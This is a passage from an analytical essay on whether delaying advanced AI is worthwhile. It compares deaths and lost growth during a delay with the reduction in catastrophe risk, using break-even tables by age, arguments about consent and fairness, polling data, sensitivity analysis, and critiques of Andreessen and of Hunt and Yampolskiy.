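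Regulators also need to learn how well safety research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator who guarantees both a monthly risk limit and a deadline has to plan for the least productive safety research that the evidence allows. If research might be 31% less productive than in Gan's main scenario, the regulator has to plan for the full year of safety work described earlier, and customers lose 13% of five years' services. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as in the main scenario, seven and a half months would be enough, and the smallest loss possible under this type of policy would be 4.1%.

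## Whose deaths and gains: age, poverty and consent

The 0.75% annual mortality hazard is a world average, and few people's own risk is close to it. In recent American life tables, about 0.1% of 25-year-olds, 0.4% of 50-year-olds and 5% of 80-year-olds die within a year. A delay that benefits young people can therefore be very bad for old people, who are much more likely to die during it.

### Break-even at 25, 50 and 80

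The table shows how much a one-year delay must lower catastrophe risk, from a starting level of 10%, to be worthwhile for someone who cares only about living longer. It uses rounded American figures. "None" means that the delay is worthwhile even if the risk doesn't fall.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Years left without AI | Break-even if AI gives 1,400 years | Break-even if AI adds 20 years |
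|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 54 | 0.02 points | none |
| 50 | 0.4% | 31 | 0.29 points | none |
| 80 | 5% | 9 | 4.7 points | 3.0 points |

An 80-year-old has a 90% chance of reaching the long life if AI is launched immediately. After a year's wait, she has a 95% chance of still being alive, so the risk of catastrophe must fall from 10% to about 5.3% to leave her as well off. A 25-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting, because a 0.1% yearly risk of death is already close to the 0.07% that Bostrom expects after a successful launch.

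Serious illness has the same effect as age. Anyone whose chance of dying within the year is much above 10% would be better off with an immediate launch at 10% risk than with a perfectly safe one next year. That includes a seriously ill person with a 50% chance of dying this year, and most people in their late eighties.

Older people have even less reason to accept a delay if treatments are slow to reach patients after launch. If treatments take ten years to arrive, an 80-year-old has only about a 40% chance of living to receive them, so she gains less from a launch. But a one-year delay then means she must also survive the year after she turns 90, an age at which more than one in ten people die each year. The delay therefore removes a larger fraction of her chance of receiving treatment than it would if treatments arrived at launch.

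These differences mean that a majority can gain from a delay that is bad on average. Suppose a year's wait lowers the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9.5%. At the world's average death rate, the delay does more harm than good, because breaking even takes a reduction of 0.61 percentage points. At American death rates, it benefits nearly everyone under about 55. The average is negative because each old person loses much more than each young person gains.

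### Extra weight for the worse off

Bostrom argues that this conflict should shorten the delay. Many theories of social welfare are *prioritarian*, meaning that they give more weight to benefits for people who are worse off. The poor and the sick have less to lose if AI kills everyone and more to gain if it goes well, and the sick and the old may not live to see a safer launch.

He gives no figure for the effect, but an example shows how large it could be. Suppose nine people in ten have a yearly death risk of 0.3%, and the tenth, who is old or ill, has a risk of 5%. The average is 0.77%, so by the simple formula a one-year delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.77 percentage points. Giving the tenth person double weight raises the required cut to 1.15 points. In Bostrom's timing formula, with a starting risk of 20% and safety work that removes 10% of the risk a year, the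 same change shortens the best delay from about 11 years to 7.

Most of this comes from how soon people will die rather than how badly they live now. If an average person's present life is half as good as life after launch, the break-even reduction for a one-year delay rises from 0.61 points to 0.64. Present quality of life matters much more when the choice is between launching and never launching, or when people heavily discount later years.

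Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to wait, on average, than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years, and it narrows but doesn't close if we compare the remaining years of people now alive. This is a better argument against a long delay than a short one. The harm from a one-year delay depends on how many people die that year, and a poor country with many young people can have a lower death rate than a rich country with many pensioners.

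The argument also assumes that the poor would get the medicine. If they had a one-in-four chance of the 1,400-year life and otherwise gained nothing, the break-even reduction for an average person would fall only slightly, from 0.61 points to 0.54, because a catastrophe would also take away that chance. If they were certain to gain only five years, waiting would be worthwhile even if the AI became no safer. In that case, giving the poor extra weight would lengthen the best delay, because they would face the same chance of being killed as everyone else for a much smaller gain.

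### Whether seventy years is enough

It is hard to say who is worse off when people differ in age. An 80-year-old has few years left but has already had many. Bostrom thinks the years someone has already had shouldn't count against them. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The 10-year-old doesn't seem to have the stronger claim. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans. By that measure, people now around 80 may be the worst off in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress.

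His example leaves out the most divisive case, in which the dose would give 20 more years to either a 25-year-old or an 80-year-old. Many would give it to the 25-year-old, who would otherwise die having lived far less. One explanation is that about seventy years make a complete life and further years add little. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and accepts that it would make the best delay significantly longer, because the old would have little at stake while the young could lose years they would probably have had anyway.

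If years after 70 count for nothing and the starting risk is 10%, the 80-year-old has no stake in the decision. For the 25-year-old and the 50-year-old, a one-year delay is worthwhile even without any gain in safety. But if life after launch is twice as good and later years aren't discounted, a one-year delay must cut the risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile for the 25-year-old, and 2.5 for the 50-year-old. They have few years that count, and the delay means spending one of them without the better life.

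Bostrom rejects the full cup view because he thinks it confuses old age with the frailty, loneliness and pain that now come with it. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. People asked to answer on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients wanted to live. National Geographic's *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* found that 64% of the general public would accept a shorter life free of physical and mental decline. Healthy people may be quicker to give up years in a survey than patients who have few left. But the 64% were refusing years of decline, so their answers are consistent with wanting many more healthy years.

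This evidence counts against the claim that life after 70 has no value. But it doesn't show that an 80-year-old's next 50 years matter as much as a 25-year-old's, and it is consistent with the weaker view that later years count for less.

### Grandparents and grandchildren

Few people care only about themselves. An 80-year-old might prefer to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, while a 25-year-old might want to speed it up for his parents' sake. Bostrom thinks these concerns roughly cancel out across the population.

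Concern for relatives can bring the break-even points of old and young closer together. If an 80-year-old cares about two 25-year-old grandchildren as much as about herself, her break-even reduction for a one-year delay falls from 4.7 points to 1.5. If a 25-year-old cares equally about himself, two parents of 50 and a grandmother of 80, his rises from 0.02 points to 1.3. The conflict between generations may therefore be much milder within families than it appears in the first table, and sharpest for old people without younger relatives.

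If priority for the worse off gives extra weight to the old, it also gives extra weight to their wishes, many of which concern younger people who would benefit from a longer delay. Bostrom considers this complication slight.

Wishes about humanity's future don't cancel out in the same way. Someone may want humanity to continue after their death, and a count of QALYs (years of life weighted by quality) omits that wish. If the 80-year-old valued humanity's survival four times as much as her own long life, her break-even reduction would fall from 4.7 points to 0.9. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests for this reason, and also because they disagree about AI's risks or misjudge what would be good for them.

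Häggström thinks that last possibility invites paternalism, because an advocate of speed could say that people are confused about what they want and then launch the AI on their behalf. He objects to this kind of paternalism, though not to all paternalism. He suspects that most people, if asked what risk of extinction they would accept for a thousand-year life, would reject the question instead of naming a percentage.

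### Who may take the gamble

Imposing a gamble on people may be wrong even if it benefits everyone on average. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising drawbridge and offers to jump it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström remarks that the driver at least asks the passengers, while the heads of AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

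Häggström asks for democratic consent rather than unanimous agreement. In medicine, informed consent lets each patient refuse, but giving everyone on Earth a veto would amount to banning any technology that affects many people. In the 2025 paper, he asks for consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. In his 2026 essay, he sets the minimum at "consent from a solid majority of the world's population".

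Consenting to one launch also doesn't mean consenting to all of them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

One reply is that delay also kills people without their consent, since nobody has asked the 62 million who die each year whether they want to wait for safer AI. In a related argument, Decker points out in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people endanger others every day by driving to work or passing on the flu, so whether an act is wrong must also depend on how large the risk is and what benefit it brings. That is true, but a driver's risk to others is tiny, and drivers have to follow laws that voters can change.

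Defenders of delay can answer that disease kills the people who die during a wait, whereas developers would themselves cause the deaths from a failed launch. This distinction is strongest before anyone has built the AI. It weakens if a government forbids the use of a finished system that would cure people, because that is more like keeping a drug from a patient. Drug regulators do this while trials continue, and some patients die. Most people accept the regulators' authority because elected legislatures granted it and can take it away.

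If launching and waiting both impose deaths, requiring consent for only one of them makes the other the default. Häggström's demand is better read as being about who decides, whichever way the decision goes. One reason to require a larger majority for launching than for a short delay is that the people still alive a year later can reverse a vote to wait, but nobody can reverse a launch that kills everyone.

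A majority can still treat a minority badly. In the earlier example, most people would gain from a delay that lowered the risk by half a percentage point, while the old and the very ill would lose heavily. People who gain from such a delay and vote for it have good reason to compensate those who lose, for instance by giving dying patients earlier access to experimental treatments.

### What people say they want

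Polls show wide support for slowing AI development, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in September that 64% of American adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) had found that 57% thought it was too fast and 2% too slow. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that 64% favoured an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Gallup found that Americans prefer to keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly, although 79% think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than other countries.

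If people judged AI mainly by their own chances of survival, old people would be the most eager to speed it up. Polls give mixed evidence on whether they are. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an Economist/YouGov survey from May in which 71% of all adults, but 79% of those aged 65 and over, said that AI was moving too fast. Blue Rose Research also found that the oldest group was the least optimistic about AI. By contrast, Balara (2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters wanted careful development, but voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to want to push ahead.

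The Fox question presented speed as a way to stay ahead of countries like China, which may explain the difference. None of these questions mentioned longer life, so the answers are weak evidence of how people would weigh it against extinction. Many respondents may not expect to benefit. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 64% thought it unlikely that AI's economic gains would benefit everyone.

*My hobby*, by the blogger nablatheta, reports a series of online polls that asked Americans about long life and superintelligence separately in 2025 and early 2026. Two thirds said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth if they could change their minds later, and 14% said they would not. But only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. People could consistently give both answers if they thought the risk was high, or if they didn't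 expect superintelligence to lengthen their lives.

Each poll had only 200 to 500 respondents, and the wording matters. A reader in the discussion of *My hobby* noticed that the question about living forever offered the choice only to the respondent, and suspected that fewer people would want everyone to have that choice. However, the answers hardly changed when nablatheta told respondents to assume that overpopulation and inequality had been solved.

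Pollsters do not seem to have asked a representative sample about this trade. The website *Should we build ASI* asks visitors to vote on a superintelligence with a 90% chance of curing all diseases and letting people live as long as they want, and a 10% chance of killing everyone. On Bostrom's assumptions, people of any age who cared only about their own life expectancy should vote yes, because even a 25-year-old could expect only about 54 more years without a launch, compared with an average of 1,260 with one. But the vote offers only yes or no. To learn how long people would wait for a lower risk, a pollster would have to add an option such as launching ten years later with a 5% risk.

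## Running the whole calculation and testing its inputs

Suppose every developer in the world launches advanced AI a year later than planned. The example below uses middling values from the earlier calculations:

- Catastrophe risk starts at 10%, and a year of safety work removes a tenth of it, so the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point.
- AI would eventually prevent 47% of deaths. Ordinary medicine and existing AI would have prevented 14% anyway, so the avertable share is 33%.
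- The new medicine arrives gradually between the sixth and tenth years after launch.
- AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year, and γ is 2.
- The discount rate is 1%, and future generations get no weight.
- Waiting adds 0.1 points of other danger, for example because less careful people might gain control of AI in the meantime.

| Step | Calculation | Running total, in points |
|---|---|---|
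| Deaths in a year | mortality hazard | 0.75 |
| Keep the deaths that AI would have prevented | × 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Discount them, because they come about eight years later | × 0.92 | 0.23 |
| Add lost growth | + 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multiply by the chance that launch goes well | × 0.9 | 0.34 |
| Subtract the benefit of postponing a possible catastrophe | − 10% × 1% | 0.24 |
| Divide by the weight on future people | ÷ 1 | 0.24 |
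| Add the danger from waiting | + 0.10 | 0.34 |

The subtraction comes from the discount rate. At 1%, a death next year counts 1% less than a death today, so delaying a 10% risk by a year is worth as much as cutting it by 0.1 percentage points. The weight on future people is how many times worse a catastrophe is than the deaths of everyone now alive. It is 1 for someone who counts only people now alive.

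The delay lowers the risk by one point, which is more than the break-even reduction of 0.34 points, so the delay is worthwhile. The difference of 0.66 points is equivalent to about 55 million lives.

### One input at a time

The next table changes one input and leaves the rest alone. "Fails" means that the delay no longer removes enough risk to break even.

| Input | Low value | Break-even reduction | High value | Break-even reduction |
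|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 2% | 0.45 points, fails | 25% | 0.13 points |
| Share of the risk that the year removes | 2% | 0.34 points, fails | 50% | 0.34 points |
| Avertable share | 10% | 0.20 points | 90% | 0.70 points |
| Lost growth | none | 0.21 points | 0.65 points (γ = 1) | 0.79 points |
| Danger from waiting | none | 0.24 points | 0.3 points | 0.54 points |
| Weight on future people | 1 | 0.34 points | 350 | 0.10 points |
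| Discount rate | 0% | 0.37 points | 5% | 0.13 points |
| Average lag before the medicine arrives | none | 0.36 points | 20 years | 0.25 points |

The 20-year lag also lowers the avertable share to 21%, because ordinary medicine has longer to catch up. If AI cures diseases without ending ageing, counting years of life instead of deaths would lower the break-even reduction to about 0.21 points.

Only the starting risk and the share of it removed can change the result on their own. The delay fails the break-even test if the starting risk is below about 4%, or if the year removes less than 3.4% of the risk. People disagree about both by far more than enough to change the result. Axios collected estimates of the starting risk ranging from 10% to 25%. The *FAQ* of PauseAI, a volunteer campaign for a pause, reports that AI researchers put the chance of a very bad outcome at 5% (the median) or 14%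 (the mean), while safety researchers' answers range from 2% to 97%. At 5%, the delay in the example only just passes, removing 0.5 percentage points of risk when it needs to remove 0.41. At 14%, it removes almost five times as much as it needs to.

The danger from waiting could also be much larger than 0.3 points if developers keep running a dangerous model during the pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* finds that a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard during the wait, while one that begins around month 13 adds about 0.2 because the model in use by then is much more capable. These figures come from a scenario with a 75% catastrophe risk. Scaling them in proportion to a 10% risk gives about 0.2 points for the early pause and 1.4 for the late one, and adding 1.4 points would reverse the example's conclusion.

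Changes to inputs that can't reverse the conclusion individually may reverse it together. If AI prevents 90% of deaths and γ is 1, the break-even reduction is 1.15 percentage points, and the delay falls just short of breaking even.

### Every combination

The first six inputs in the table each have a low, middle and high value, which gives 729 combinations. The delay is worthwhile in 558 of them (77%), and in 154 (63%) of the 243 in which future people get no weight.

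The inputs can be ranked by how often the verdict changes as each one moves from its lowest value to its highest while the other five stay fixed.

| Input | Verdict reversed, all combinations | Verdict reversed, if only people alive now count |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that the year removes | 47% | 64% |
| Starting risk | 46% | 59% |
| Danger from waiting | 24% | 14% |
| Weight on future people | 22% | not varied |
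| Avertable share | 9% | 22% |
| Lost growth | 9% | 21% |

The ranking of the inputs depends on the range tested for each. If the ranges included late pauses with a dangerous model still running, the danger from waiting would rank higher. But the top two inputs are well ahead of the rest, and they also have the least evidence behind them.

The weight given to future people changes which other inputs deserve attention. If they count heavily, deaths and lost income during the delay barely affect the result, which depends mainly on whether waiting removes more danger than it adds. If only people alive now count, it matters a good deal whether AI will end ageing or just modestly reduce heart disease.

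### Inputs that hardly matter

Population size cancels out here, as it did in the simple formula and in Jones's growth model. Small errors in the death rate don't matter much either. Using INED's 0.77% instead of 0.75% moves the break-even reduction from 0.34 to 0.35 points.

For a one-year delay, the effects of a higher discount rate largely offset each other. Raising the rate from zero to 5% reduces the loss due to deaths from 0.25 points to 0.17, since the deaths come years later, and gives postponing the catastrophe a benefit of half a point. But it also raises the loss due to slower growth from about 0.05 points to 0.43, because the early years, when people are poorest, count for more of the total.

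A better life after launch matters at first and then stops mattering. In Bostrom's timing model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to a certain level. With his death rate, a 3% discount rate and safety work that removes 10% of the risk a year, that level is 15% if life after launch is no better than now and 25% if it is twice as good. If life is ten times as good it is 32%, and if life is a thousand times as good it is 34%. The level can never exceed

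(death rate + discount rate) ÷ (death rate + discount rate + rate of safety progress)

however wonderful life becomes. As with a longer life, a better one raises the loss from dying during the wait and the loss from a failed launch in the same proportion. Someone who argues for speed by describing how marvellous the future will be is therefore adding very little after the first few improvements.

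### When benefits and dangers go together

The 729 combinations include a nearly harmless AI that prevents 90% of deaths and a very dangerous one that prevents hardly any. Neither is likely, because an AI capable of reversing ageing is probably also capable of taking control from people, while one that only reads scans faster may pose little threat. Jones makes this point about income, writing that the world in which AI transforms living standards is also the one "that seems most likely to pose existential risk".

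A second link concerns the difficulty of safety work. If the risk is high because alignment is hard, a year of research would remove only a small share of it, but a year could remove a lot if the risk is high because companies have neglected easy precautions.

The next table compares these possibilities for someone who counts only people alive now. The linked versions pair a 2% risk with a 10% avertable share, a 10% risk with a 33% share, and a 25% risk with a 90% share. The last two rows also pair each level of risk with one rate of safety progress.

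| How the inputs combine | Combinations in which the delay is worthwhile | Average risk removed | Average break-even reduction | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63% | 2.5 points | 0.51 points | 2.0 points |
| Dangerous AI brings more medicine | 65% | 2.5 points | 0.49 points | 2.1 points |
| The same, and safety work is slowest where risk is highest | 81% | 0.83 points | 0.49 points | 0.34 points |
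| The same, but safety work is fastest where risk is highest | 67% | 4.5 points | 0.49 points | 4.0 points |

Assuming that a more dangerous AI would also bring greater medical benefits changes the results surprisingly little. This assumption excludes the combinations least favourable to delay, in which a safe AI nearly ends ageing and waiting is worthwhile in only 5 of 27 cases, but it also excludes the most favourable ones, in which a dangerous AI offers little medical benefit and waiting is worthwhile in 26 of 27.

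The link between risk and safety progress matters far more. If safety work is slowest where the risk is highest, the average net gain from the delay falls by about five sixths, even though the delay is worthwhile in more of the combinations. This is because the link excludes the combinations where delay is clearly not worthwhile, such as removing a fiftieth of a 2% risk, but also those with the largest gains, such as halving a 25% risk. Someone who believes that alignment is very hard should therefore be careful about combining a high risk with fast safety progress in one argument.

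Calculating from averages alone hides all this. The average starting risk in the grid is 12.3%, and the average share removed is 20.7%. Multiplying them gives a reduction of 2.5 percentage points, about five times the average break-even reduction, which appears to strongly favor waiting. That average is correct if the inputs are independent, but over half of it comes from the one combination in nine that halves a 25% risk, and the delay still does harm in 37% of cases. If safety work is slowest where the risk is highest, the true average is 0.83 points.

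The grid treats every value as equally likely, but people usually think some values are more likely than others. Readers can use a spreadsheet to replace the three values of each input with their own and assign a probability to each. The pairing of risk and safety progress deserves more of that effort than the death rate.

### A checklist for other people's calculations

Most faulty calculations contain one of a few errors, each with a visible sign. The last column shows how much each error changes the result in an example from this or an earlier section.

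| Fault | Sign | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk used in place of the reduction | There is one figure for the risk and none for the risk after the delay | 10 points of benefit instead of 1 |
| A pause counted as an equal delay | The deaths cover exactly as many weeks as the pause | 14 to 21 times too many deaths for Anthropic's six-week pause, on Lifland's estimate |
| Every death assumed avertable | The deaths come to about 62 million a year, or 170,000 a day | Three times too many if the avertable share is 33% |
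| Gains counted twice | Lost income appears beside deaths from poverty | 0.48 points instead of 0.40 |
| Unequal horizons | Patients gain centuries, but victims of a catastrophe lose only decades | 26 points instead of 0.75 |
| An unstated view on future people | The argument is about "humanity", with no word on whether that includes people not yet born | 0.34 points or 0.10 |
| Precision that the inputs cannot support | The answer has three digits and no range | "0.341 points", when plausible inputs give anything from below zero to 1.5 |

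PauseAI's *FAQ* has an example of the fault at the top of the table. It asks whether you would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing. Most people wouldn't, but 14% is the total risk, and a passenger deciding whether to wait for tomorrow's flight would need to know how much safer the plane will be by then. Staying at home also has no downside in this comparison. A passenger who needed to reach a hospital would weigh the risk differently, which is why Bostrom prefers the example of risky surgery.

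Using the total risk makes delay look too good. Counting a pause as an equally long delay, assuming that every death is avertable, and counting gains twice all make delay look too bad. Because these errors can cancel out, an argument for either side can contain several of them and still reach the right conclusion by luck.

### "Any deceleration of AI will cost lives"

Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He then calls deaths that an AI could have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder".

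The passage gives no figure for catastrophe risk, before or after a slowdown, so it covers only one side of the comparison. In the worked example, the year's delay leads to about 20 million deaths from the loss of new medicine. It also saves 83 million lives in expectation. Both statements are true, but only the second is a basis for deciding whether to wait. If letting people die for want of AI is murder, then killing them with an AI that another year of work would have made safe seems to be murder too.

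"Any deceleration" is also too broad, because a company that postpones a training run and catches up later may not delay anything that would have saved a patient. The causes of death Andreessen lists are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. Injuries of every kind and all the smaller causes together make up only about 7% of deaths, so the claim depends on how much AI reduces deaths from heart disease, cancer and old age. The manifesto calls present medicine primitive compared with what people and machines could achieve together, but it doesn't estimate how many deaths that would prevent.

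Andreessen's view on future people weakens his case against delay. He looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more, and then to far more people on other planets. If those lives count, extinction is at least six times as bad as the deaths of everyone alive today. The break-even reduction in the worked example then falls from 0.34 points to about 0.14, including 0.10 to offset the danger from waiting.

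Barnett's narrower claim still stands: slowing AI causes a net loss of life if it delays useful medicine without making a catastrophe less likely. Supporting it requires evidence about safety progress.

### "There's no hurry to develop superintelligence"

The lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy make the opposite claim in their 2023 essay *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. With stakes this high, they write, "it is not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence" that people can control AI. They want a pause now and add that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence."

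Delay matters to the people who will die this year. The essay counts no harm from waiting, which amounts to assuming that AI could avert none of the deaths that occur in the meantime. It also requires certainty that disaster will be avoided. That standard rules out every option, including waiting, because nobody can be sure that a world without superintelligence will avoid nuclear war or an engineered plague.

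The essay's treatment of future people is better. It follows Toby Ord in counting a future that could last billions of years, and this assumption is explicit in the text. On that view, the medical benefits lost to a year's delay are a small matter, though the danger from waiting still counts.

The larger difficulty is that Hunt and Yampolskiy believe the control problem has no solution. If they are right, safety work during a pause removes little or none of the risk, and the pause has no natural end. Their premises are a better argument for never building superintelligence than for building it later. They compare building it to Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". Five rounds in six chambers would be a risk of 83%. At that level, delay is worthwhile in the worked example even if the AI gets no safer, but only because postponing an 83% risk by a year is worth 0.83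 points at a 1% discount rate. This result depends mostly on the 83% figure and very little on the principle that only certainty is acceptable.

When the risk is small, the principle has to be justified without the calculation. Fortune (2025) quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio as saying of extinction that even "a 1% chance it could happen" is "not acceptable". With a starting risk of 1% and the example's other values, a one-year delay would have to remove nearly half of that risk to break even for people alive today. For someone who gives future generations great weight, removing a tenth would be enough. If the starting risk is below about 0.5%, a one-year delay would be a net loss for people alive today even if it made AI perfectly safe.
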